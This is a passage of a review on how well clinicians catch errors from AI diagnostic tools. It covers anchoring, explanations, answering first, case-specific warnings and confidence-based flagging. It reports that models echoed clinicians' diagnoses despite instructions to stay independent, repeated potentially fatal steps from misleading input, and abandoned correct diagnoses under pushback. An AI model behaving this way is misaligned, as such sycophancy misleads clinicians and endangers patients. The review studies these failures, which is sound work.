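Physicians also made better diagnoses with the assistant. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three in an adjusted 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it, although consultations took 10.7% longer. Clinicians can therefore accept some of a tool's mistakes and still do better overall than they would alone. The comparison somewhat overstates the tool's benefit, because physicians without it were not allowed to look anything up, which they would do in practice. The authors' affiliations include the company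 that makes the assistant.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital five real cases each. The physicians made a diagnosis alone, answered again after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and answered a third time after seeing the model's reasoning. The researchers called the model's response "biased" when the correct diagnosis was not on the list. After a biased response, the odds that a physician's answer stayed the same or got worse were about 46 times as high as after a response that included the correct diagnosis. The confidence interval ran from 6 to almost 5,900, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The result can also mislead as a measure of harm, because it counts unchanged answers together with worse ones.

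Even a precise estimate would be weak evidence of whether physicians were misled, because the outcome combines answers that got worse with answers that stayed the same. A list without the correct diagnosis gives a physician no obvious way to improve. A haematologist who dismissed all ten suggestions and kept her own answer would count towards the 46. The physicians rated biased responses as less useful, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that anyone noticed the problem in time.

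### Do clinicians learn that a tool is wrong?

A clinician who misses individual errors might still notice over time that a tool is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients "highly sensitive" to a new drug and half "lowly sensitive". The physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and learned at once whether the patient recovered.

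The labels were unrelated to recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

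| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Lowly sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug works equally for all** | | | |
| Share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Drug works for nobody** | | | |
| Share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Average effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians followed the labels when they prescribed and still believed them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, they rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither that rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how much they prescribed.

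Part of the explanation in the first experiment is that the physicians' own prescribing made the labels look right. A physician who prescribed at the average rates would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but only about 14 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones, because she had treated fewer of them. To discover that the labels were false, she would have had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, and she had left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated. Doctors find it hard to withhold a drug from patients who are supposed to benefit, even in an experiment.

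That can't explain the second experiment, where about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group regardless of treatment. The recoveries gave physicians no reason to rate the drug differently for the two labels, but they still rated it 20 points higher for "highly sensitive" patients. They also rated it moderately effective for patients it didn't help. Vinas and colleagues attribute this partly to a causal illusion, in which people who often give a treatment and often see recoveries conclude that the treatment causes the recoveries.

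Vinas and colleagues also discuss a more charitable reading. The disease was unfamiliar, nobody told the physicians whether the AI had been validated, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Prescribing by the label was defensible under those conditions. Rating a useless drug at 67.6 is harder to defend, because the physicians were asked what the drug had done and had just seen it have no effect.

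No single patient's outcome could have revealed the fault, because even with good labels a "highly sensitive" patient may fail to recover and a "lowly sensitive" patient may recover. A clinician who checks outputs one at a time therefore can't find this kind of error, however carefully she looks. Finding it requires comparing outcomes across many patients, which is even harder in real clinics because the results of treatment arrive late or never.

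### Why errors get through

Anchoring is probably the most familiar mechanism. A clinician who has seen an answer starts from it and usually adjusts too little. Working memory holds only about four items, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, so she can weigh few diagnoses at once, and a suggestion immediately takes up one of those places. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, argues that an early recommendation can lead the clinician to settle on an answer before comparing the alternatives. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a 2023 review, cites a study in which physicians were more likely to accept correct suggestions than to reject incorrect ones.

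People also defer more to an output when it takes more work to confirm or refute, a difficulty Lyell and Coiera call verification complexity. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, reports the same relationship. This fits the earlier finding outside medicine that people relied more on AI when its explanations took more effort to understand. The physicians in the drug experiments would have found almost any label easier to accept than to check, because checking meant keeping track of four separate recovery rates over 60 patients.

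Verification complexity also makes the cost model less favourable than it first appears. The model treats the time a check takes and its chance of success as separate. If people defer more to the AI when checking is hard, then the outputs that take longest to check are also the ones on which a check is least likely to catch an error. Clinicians may not use the extra time a hospital allows for difficult outputs.

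Errors from language models are also hard to catch because they sound as plausible as correct statements, which NEJM Clinician calls a "fluency trap." Readers can often tell from hesitant or clumsy wording that a human writer is unsure, but Liu and colleagues note that language models express high confidence whether or not they are right. Asking the model to explain its answer may not help. Greengrass points out that the explanation also needs checking and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In the blood disease study, showing physicians the model's full reasoning did not reduce the effect of a biased list.

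Time pressure presumably makes all of this worse, although there is little direct evidence. According to an editorial on the Jabbour experiment, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, the usual time pressures of clinical work are likely to compound these errors. Greengrass distinguishes an outpatient risk score, which a doctor has time to think over, from advice during an urgent procedure, which she may have to act on before she can question it. Cusacovich and colleagues studied workload directly. The assistant seemed to help less when a physician had seen more simulated patients in the previous two hours, but the result was not statistically significant.

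Complacency towards a tool that is usually right is the hardest mechanism to study. None of the experiments described here compared frequent errors with rare ones, so they don't show how steeply detection falls as errors become rarer. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* found that the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect suggestions did not affect how readily they accepted later ones. If an error doesn't make people more cautious over the next few cases, occasional errors in a hospital are unlikely to keep them alert for months.

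Clinicians can miss errors because they lack knowledge, even when they are paying attention. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failures about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training people to resist bias has produced inconsistent results. A physician who has never seen a rare blood disease can study the AI's list carefully for an hour and still not realise that the right diagnosis is missing.

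### Does experience protect against wrong advice?

Experience helps clinicians catch errors, but the experiments don't support relying on it. When suggestions were wrong in the mammography study, very experienced radiologists resisted them more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still got most of those cases wrong. Liu and colleagues report that trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect outputs more often. But the physicians in the first drug experiment averaged 13 years of experience and showed the same pattern as members of the public in an earlier version of the study. Experience with patients may be little use for judging a classification system from its results.

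Less experienced clinicians also gain most when the AI is right. In the blood disease study, doctors who had just finished their residency and specialists from other fields improved significantly after seeing the model's suggestions, but haematologists, who started from a higher level, did not. Cusacovich and colleagues found a similar pattern when they divided their 13 physicians into four groups by unaided accuracy. The assistant raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points in the weakest group and made no clear difference in the strongest.

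The assistant also raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by about 8 points in the easiest, so it may have led physicians away from answers they would have got right. Some of this is probably a statistical artefact. The researchers ranked physicians and cases by unaided results from the same study, so anyone who had an unlucky run without the assistant would appear to improve with it. Cusacovich and colleagues describe these comparisons as a source of hypotheses rather than findings.

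If the pattern holds, doctors without specialist training benefit most from good advice but are least able to recognise bad advice. That would be a problem for tools meant to extend care to places without specialists.

### Physicians who filtered AI advice well

The most encouraging recent result comes from a Google study, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026). Nine primary care physicians wrote management plans for 200 written cases, with one physician per case. After submitting a plan, the physician saw a Gemini model's recommendation and could revise the plan. An automated grader then compared the initial and final plans with published clinical guidance.

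The share of plans that followed the guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. Fifty-one plans moved to a better grade and six to a worse one. Physicians added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4.0% of cases, dropped a necessary test in 3.5%, and dropped a necessary treatment, consultation or follow-up in 0.5%. They used the AI more in specialist cases, where they needed it more, leaving only 7.5% of their plans unchanged compared with 22% in ordinary clinic cases. In one case, the model recommended starting a thyroid hormone before the confirmatory test, and the physician rejected that advice but accepted other suggestions.

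These results look very different from those of the earlier Google trial, in which physicians' edits to the AI's diagnoses did more harm than good. One important difference is that physicians here had already committed to a plan and used the AI to find what they had left out, whereas in the Google trial they started with the AI's finished work. Other experiments have tested whether writing an answer first makes people better at rejecting errors.

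The study provides much less evidence about whether physicians catch dangerous errors, because there were hardly any to catch. The researchers planted none, and when physicians graded plans that the AI had written by itself for these 200 cases, they found only one major error, defined as a contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed life-threatening sign. A physician who accepted everything the AI suggested would have appeared to judge its advice well. The results support the conclusion that access to an AI whose advice was mostly good improved physicians' plans and led to few harmful changes.

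Even the improvement may be smaller than it looks. No comparison group revised its plans without AI, so some of the gain may come from clinicians taking a second look at the case. The grader was itself a Gemini model. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that grading against detailed guidance may reward long, checklist-style plans. Such plans can mean more tests and referrals without better care. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work.

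The physicians also seem to have disregarded some good advice. Every Gemini model scored at least 71.6% alone on a larger set of similar cases, slightly above the 70.0% that physicians reached with Gemini's help. The comparison is rough because the cases were not identical, but a low rate of harmful edits can coexist with a fair amount of underreliance.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

Researchers use high error rates so that a study includes enough errors to analyze. With 12 wrong suggestions among 40 mammograms, 27 radiologists had 324 opportunities to catch an error. If only 1% of suggestions had been wrong, they would have had about 11, too few to compare experienced with inexperienced readers or to measure anything with confidence.

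The overall loss of accuracy in an experiment doesn't carry over to practice, because it depends on how often the tool is wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time with correct suggestions and 20% of the time with wrong ones. When 30% of suggestions are wrong, their overall accuracy is about 62%. If they behaved the same way with a tool that was wrong 4% of the time, it would be about 77%. They would be just as overreliant, but far fewer patients would be affected.

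Clinicians could well catch a smaller share of errors in practice than participants do in laboratory studies. Clinicians using a reliable tool have almost no reason to be suspicious, unlike participants who see a wrong suggestion in every third or fourth case. If radiologists catch 20% of errors when 300 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, there is little reason to think they would still catch 20% when only 40 are.

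Other differences point the opposite way. Mistakes about fictitious patients don't hurt anyone or lead to lawsuits. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment with only eight cases, lists among its limitations that a web-based test can't fully reproduce the risk of a real decision. Its participants were also less experienced than doctors in general, which probably made them more likely to follow advice. A physician who suspects an error in a written case can't re-examine the patient, look up last year's scan or call a colleague. Experiments also measure only the physician's own check, while in a hospital, pharmacists, order checks and follow-up visits can also catch errors she misses, as Bergamaschi and colleagues point out.

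It would be a mistake to use the mammography study's 20% or 45% as the detection rate for a particular hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly concludes that the evidence as a whole does not establish how large or lasting the harm from reliance is. The experiments do show that a qualified clinician who is present and has access to the evidence can still miss an error. A safety case that assumes clinicians will catch nearly all errors has little experimental support.

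A hospital that wants its own figure could copy the Spanish study's design by running the tool on every case, hiding its output from clinicians in a random half, and waiting for the final diagnoses. Comparing the two halves would show how often clinicians repeat the tool's errors because they saw its output. However, even with 98 wrong suggestions, the Spanish study produced a confidence interval almost 40 percentage points wide. A hospital whose tool is wrong 1% of the time would need nearly 10,000 cases to collect that many errors.

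## Can better interfaces or procedures make checking more reliable?

If clinicians miss too many of a tool's errors, a hospital can change what they see or what they have to do before they accept an output. Under the cost rule, a good remedy raises d (the chance that a check catches an error) without adding much to c (the cost of the check) or f (the chance that the clinician overrides a correct output). Most trials measure overall accuracy, which mixes d with f and leaves out c.

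### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to have clinicians commit to their own answer before the software shows its answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance so that a person has to think the decision through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. The physicians in Google's management-plan study wrote a plan first, then used the AI's advice well, but the study had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

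*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, tested three designs that withheld the AI's recommendation at first. With these designs, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations but, as Vasconcelos points out, also fewer correct ones. The designs that most reduced overreliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

Rejecting more correct outputs can cancel the benefit of catching more errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, a clinician who catches 70% of the errors instead of 60% catches four more. If she also rejects another 0.5% of the correct outputs, she adds about five new errors.

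The most direct test in medicine found no benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. They told the physicians that the system was 96% accurate. A randomly chosen half saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half listened, answered and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, and could then listen again and change their own.

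The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The researchers edited the AI's answers so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as another sign that something was wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Since there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, the physicians accepted 42% of its wrong answers there. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answer averaged 52% in that block, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. The gap between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but the groups did not differ overall. The reported averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27 percentage points for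 the gap in the last block. Because that interval includes zero, answering first may have done no harm, but the trial provides no evidence that it helped.

The physicians who answered first showed no significant decline in unassisted accuracy over the four blocks. From the second block on, however, they were less accurate after seeing the AI's answer than before, so some must have changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. Their confidence in their first answers also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system. Afterwards, only six of the 48 reported unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly.

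The trial has clear limits. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, and no participant could examine a patient or look up their history. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results, and the mismatched traces make the last block hard to interpret. On the other hand, an AI that is wrong ten times in a row should be easier to notice than most real malfunctions.

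The type of task may explain why the Google physicians did better. A physician who has written a management plan can add a test that the AI suggests without giving up anything she wrote. But when the only answers are "normal" and "abnormal", a physician who disagrees with the AI has to either change her answer or reject the AI's.

Answering first can also make clinicians rely too little on AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes evidence that physicians often dismiss correct AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions. Other kinds of forcing have also had mixed results. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. The methods worked least well for participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably most need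 the interruption.

Collecting a first answer still has advantages. Schlicker and colleagues note that it may preserve diagnostic skill, although it takes longer. It also records what clinicians thought before the AI influenced them. In the heart-sound trial, comparing the physicians' first answers with the AI's would have shown a sharp drop in agreement, even though most of the physicians noticed nothing.

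### Which opinion should come first?

Clinicians might anchor less on the AI's answer if they gave their own first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared this order with the reverse, using 70 American physicians and a customised GPT-4. One group read the AI's analysis of a written case before answering. The other answered first, using ordinary resources such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise. For both groups, the system could produce a table showing where the physician and the AI agreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

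| | AI first | AI second | Ordinary resources only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% | 75% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds | Not reported |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, as could the difference in time. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The scores for ordinary resources come from the AI-second group's answers before they saw the AI, so part of that group's improvement may come from taking a second look.

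Both orders therefore seem better than no AI, and going first gave clinicians no measurable advantage. But the researchers planted no errors, and the AI scored 87% by itself, so a physician who simply followed its advice would score well. The AI still made some decisions worse. In the AI-second group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to their collaborative design, because an earlier trial with the same cases and ordinary GPT-4 found no clear benefit. That comparison is weak because 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one, and the model may have changed between the trials.

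The trial also showed that the AI anchors on the clinician's diagnoses when it is asked second. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% when it had not. This happened even though the system had instructions to analyse the case independently. A physician who sees her own diagnoses repeated may think a second opinion has confirmed them.

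*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in simulations. It tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 published cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning attached. When an expert's reasoning was attached, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. Part of that gain came from repeating the expert's list, which contained the correct diagnosis. When the attached reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

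The misleading reasoning also included harmful next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest. On average, the models repeated 32% of the steps that expert raters thought could lead to a patient's death, counting any step that appeared in at least one of 20 runs. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut this to 5% and preserved 73% of the helpful steps that experts had proposed. Lopez and colleagues also tested telling three models that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning. This recovered the correct diagnoses lost to misleading input, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

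Arguing with the model is a poor way to find out whether it is right. When GPT-4o had the wrong diagnosis and the simulated clinician argued for the correct one, it always switched. When it had the correct diagnosis and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, it switched 97% of the time. GPT-5 with extended reasoning switched about 27% of the time when its diagnosis was wrong and 6% to 7% of the time when it was correct. A model that rarely switches is a more independent second reader, but a clinician who spots its mistake will have trouble correcting it.

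Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians who use easily swayed models get the AI's analysis before they share their own. This keeps clinicians from influencing the model, but it lets the model influence them. Software could avoid both problems by sending the case to the model without the clinician's answer and hiding the model's answer until the clinician has committed to one. The heart-sound trial suggests that clinicians might still defer to the model after seeing its answer, so a hospital would also need a rule for disagreements, such as the arbitration used in breast screening.

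### When do explanations help?

Explanations are supposed to let clinicians see why the AI gave an answer and reject it if the reasons are bad. But in a 2023 experiment by Jabbour's team, explanations did not measurably reduce the loss of accuracy caused by biased AI. Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* puts that loss at eleven points.

One possible reason, which Fok argues for, is that an explanation helps only if it makes the answer easier to check. Experiments outside medicine fit this well. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In another study it cites, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI showed part of its solution than when it showed no explanation, and fewer still when it showed the complete solution. In data analysis, users could check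 and correct the AI's work more easily when it was divided into steps and assumptions they could edit.

Greengrass separates systems that people can inspect directly from those that generate their own explanations. A traditional risk score that adds points for age, blood pressure and kidney function is the first kind. A clinician can add up the points again and see which one is wrong, but she can't check a language model's explanation that way.

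Explanations did better in a larger clinical test. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases with CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The others received one of three outputs from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

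| What the radiologist saw | Change in accuracy compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) | AI's own accuracy | Wrong AI diagnoses accepted when the explanation was also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for the whole list | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% | 30.4% |

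Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. The table gives little support for that explanation, because radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning received better advice. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the AI's correctness. But in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the researchers found no significant benefit from the reasoning. That comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference, so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

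More worryingly, radiologists who received a ranked list of diagnoses were much more likely to accept a wrong first choice, even though such lists are meant to keep physicians open to alternatives. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one was further down the list. These figures rest on few cases, and the cases that GPT-4 got wrong differed between formats. Even so, hospitals should not assume that showing alternatives makes clinicians more critical.

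*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises both explanations and cognitive forcing for centring on the machine's recommendation, and proposes tools built around the hypotheses the decision-maker is considering. For the endocrinologist, such a tool might show which features of the nodule point to a cyst and which to cancer, without recommending a diagnosis. This would probably make individual claims easier to check, since she could look for each feature on the ultrasound image, but she would still have to do the work of deciding.

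### Warnings about particular answers

Clinicians might check more effectively if they knew which answers to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this with 72 physicians who had training in AI. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, but the researchers had planted serious errors in three of them. Half saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings, which the researchers averaged.

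Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score combines the flawed and the sound cases, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting errors. The trial also can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the coloured light. The light seems the more likely cause, because a general accuracy figure doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. In the heart-sound trial, a high advertised accuracy may even have made physicians too trusting.

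The result might not carry over fully to ordinary use, because researchers inserted the errors, and other language models can probably spot an inserted error more easily than one they would have made themselves. If all four models share a gap in their knowledge, the light will be green even though the answer is wrong. A false green could do more harm than no light, because it gives the physician a reason not to check the answer.

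### Training and links to sources

The available trials provide little evidence on whether training works. In the earlier trial of planted errors in ChatGPT's advice, physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy were still susceptible to the errors. The course may still have helped, since physicians without it might have done even worse. Both groups in the trial of warnings also had training, so comparing them doesn't show its effect either.

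*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a teaching exercise in which 185 medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, ranked possible diagnoses for a case, and ranked them again after using a chatbot. Their accuracy rose, but because no group skipped the lecture, the effect of the lecture can't be separated from the effect of the chatbot. A useful trial would randomly assign clinicians to training or no training, then measure how often they accept wrong outputs and reject right ones.

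*The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) proposes that supervisors ask trainees why they consulted an AI tool, whether evidence supports that use, and what information they gave it. These questions would reveal some mistakes that a reader can't see in the output, such as a leading question or a missing test result. Asking them also takes up a supervisor's time, and the paper offers them as a teaching framework rather than a tested remedy.

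The same article states that references to primary sources make it easy for clinicians to double-check AI answers. This is plausible for a specific claim, such as a drug dose, but it is a judgement about design, not a measurement. Links help only if clinicians open them and notice when the source doesn't support the claim. Hunton and colleagues point out that a correctly cited answer may still omit how certain it is or which alternatives the model considered.

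### Which remedies are worth the extra work?

Case-specific warnings have the best evidence so far, although that evidence is one preprint with 72 physicians. Unlike most other remedies, they give clinicians new information about whether the AI's answer is wrong. Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's recommendation is meant to make them think harder about the same evidence, but physicians in the heart-sound trial had already interpreted much of the evidence correctly and still deferred to the AI.

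Requiring clinicians to record their own answer first is worthwhile where they would form one anyway. The endocrinologist examines the nodule before she sees the flag, so recording her opinion takes a few seconds. With a tool that drafts discharge summaries, the clinician would have to write the summary herself first, so the tool would save no time. A hospital that adopts the rule should do so to maintain skills and support monitoring, and should not rely on it to catch errors.

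Explanations are worth reading when they point to something the clinician can check quickly, such as a laboratory value or a mark on a scan. A page of fluent reasoning takes longer to read than a bare diagnosis, and it did not make the radiologists in Spitzer's study any better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. Ranked lists look worse still, since they added text and were associated with more acceptance of wrong answers. Training may be worthwhile for other reasons, but until a trial compares trained with untrained clinicians, a hospital has no grounds for assuming that staff who have taken a course will catch more errors.

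## How can a system choose which outputs a clinician should check?

A hospital can warn clinicians about particular answers only if something can tell which answers are doubtful. Selective flagging depends on the same ability and asks more of it, because clinicians check only the flagged outputs. It works in four steps:

1. The software gives each output a doubt score, such as one minus the probability it assigns to its own answer.
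2. The hospital sets a threshold for that score.
3. Outputs above the threshold go to a clinician, and the others go through.
4. Using cases with known answers, the hospital measures how many of the outputs that went through were wrong.

Coverage is the share of outputs that the software does not flag. With a lower threshold, the software flags more outputs and coverage falls. If the doubt score tends to be higher for wrong outputs, the error rate among the remaining outputs falls too. A graph of that error rate against coverage is called a risk-coverage curve. The table gives some points on such a curve for the tool in the earlier example, which makes 40 errors in 1,000 outputs.

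| Outputs flagged | Coverage | Errors left unflagged | Error rate among unflagged outputs | Errors per 100 flags added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40 | 4.0% | |
| 50 | 95% | 28 | 2.9% | 24 |
| 100 | 90% | 21 | 2.3% | 14 |
| 200 | 80% | 12 | 1.5% | 9 |
| 400 | 60% | 5 | 0.8% | 3.5 |
| 600 | 40% | 2 | 0.5% | 1.5 |

If the doubt score were useless, the error rate would stay at 4% in every row. Here the first 50 flags contain 12 errors and the last 200 contain three. A vendor who advertises an error rate of 0.5% should also state the coverage, because in this example clinicians would have to check 60% of the outputs to reach that rate.

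### Where to set the threshold

The classic answer is C. K. Chow's rule. Suppose an error has a penalty of 1 and a referral to a person has a penalty of r. The system should refer a case when the probability of the software's top answer is below 1 − r. For example, if that probability is 90%, letting the answer through has an average penalty of 0.1, because one such answer in ten is wrong. Referring the case has a penalty of r, so the system should refer it if r is below 0.1.

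This is the break-even rule, p × d × H > c, for a check that catches every error (d = 1). If H is set to 1 and c to r, the rule becomes p > r, where p is one minus the top probability. If a check takes two minutes and an error does 100 minutes' worth of harm, r is 0.02 and the system should refer any case whose top probability is below 98%.

If the clinician catches only 60% of errors, the break-even chance of error rises from 2% to 3.3%, and the system should refer only answers with less than about a 96.7% chance of being correct. The worse clinicians are at finding errors, the fewer outputs are worth sending to them. The errors remain, though, so a hospital in this position may need a better check or a better tool rather than a different threshold.

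The same arithmetic determines which row of the table to choose. Assuming, as before, that each error causes 100 minutes of harm, a four-minute check that catches 85% of errors breaks even when 4.7% of the outputs are wrong. Going from 100 flags to 200 is therefore worthwhile, because 9% of the added outputs are wrong, but going on to 400 is not, because only 3.5% of those added are wrong.

*Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* says the threshold for referring a case to a dermatologist has to reflect how many dermatologists are available, how urgent the cases are, and how harmful a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. The thresholds tested in the study reduced missed cancers among the cases the software kept, but the paper says they are not meant for clinical use.

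### Calibrated confidence and conformal prediction

Chow's rule works only if confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 98% of the answers given 98% confidence are correct. If only 90% of them are correct, a threshold at 98% lets through five times as many errors as the hospital expects. To measure calibration, researchers group outputs by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its outputs that were correct. The average gap is the expected calibration error.

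Developers can often correct a poorly calibrated model without retraining it. They use cases with known answers to fit a formula that adjusts the model's stated confidence to match its observed accuracy. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. For an overconfident model, that number is greater than one, which lowers the model's confidence.

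Useful flags require discrimination, meaning that correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A tool can be perfectly calibrated without it. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) points out that a model that reports the average rate of disease for every patient is perfectly calibrated. Similarly, a tool that gave all 1,000 outputs a confidence of 96% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help a clinician find the 40 errors. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

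Recalibration usually changes the confidence scores but not the order of the cases. If the order stays the same, a hospital that always flags the most doubtful 20% will flag the same patients as before. Calibration helps a hospital decide where to put the threshold, but the threshold is useful only if the scores discriminate between correct and incorrect outputs.

With conformal prediction, the software lists possible diagnoses instead of giving only one. Developers first take past cases and record the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis in each. They then find the cut-off that about 90% of those probabilities reach, say 15%. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. About 90% of these lists will contain the true diagnosis, even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, provided that new patients resemble the past ones.

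A hospital could skip the clinician's check when the system lists one diagnosis and require it when the system lists several or none. But the 90% rate of including the correct diagnosis applies to all the lists together. If 700 of 1,000 patients get a single diagnosis, the 100 expected misses could all be among those 700, and about 14% of the unchecked diagnoses would be wrong, so the hospital still has to measure errors in the single-diagnosis group directly.

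### Flagging by doubt or by harm

Chow's rule treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are in medicine. Humpherys and Jones illustrate this with hypothetical figures for a patient with chest discomfort. The software ranks acid reflux first, with a probability of 52%, and gives a combined 30% to three dangerous causes: a blocked heart artery, a blood clot in the lung, and a tear in the aorta. In the example, only 0.1% of patients with reflux die or have a cardiac arrest within 30 days, but weighting each diagnosis's risk by its probability gives this patient a risk of 5.6%. The tear in the aorta accounts for more than a third of that risk, despite a probability of only 4%.

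A doubt score would probably flag this patient, because 52% is low. But if the software gave 96% to reflux and 4% to a torn aorta, a 95% threshold would not flag the case, even though about 2% of such patients would die or have a cardiac arrest on the same hypothetical figures. The same threshold would flag a rash that was equally likely to be either of two harmless conditions with the same treatment, although a wrong answer would hardly matter.

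Flagging by severity means multiplying the chance of each error by the harm it would do, adding up the results, and referring the case when the total outweighs the burden of a check. Humpherys and Jones note that this kind of calculation assumes a diagnosis is equally dangerous for everyone who has it, and that when this is false, the weighted risk can be less accurate than a well-chosen label.

Without using probabilities, a hospital can more simply require a check on every output that could lead to, say, stopping a blood thinner, however confident the software is. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose a similar but untested system, with extra verification where an error would be most dangerous. Inexpensive models would do the first screening, stronger models would judge the ambiguous or risky cases, and clinicians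 would see only the cases that remained unresolved or had high stakes.

### Learning to defer

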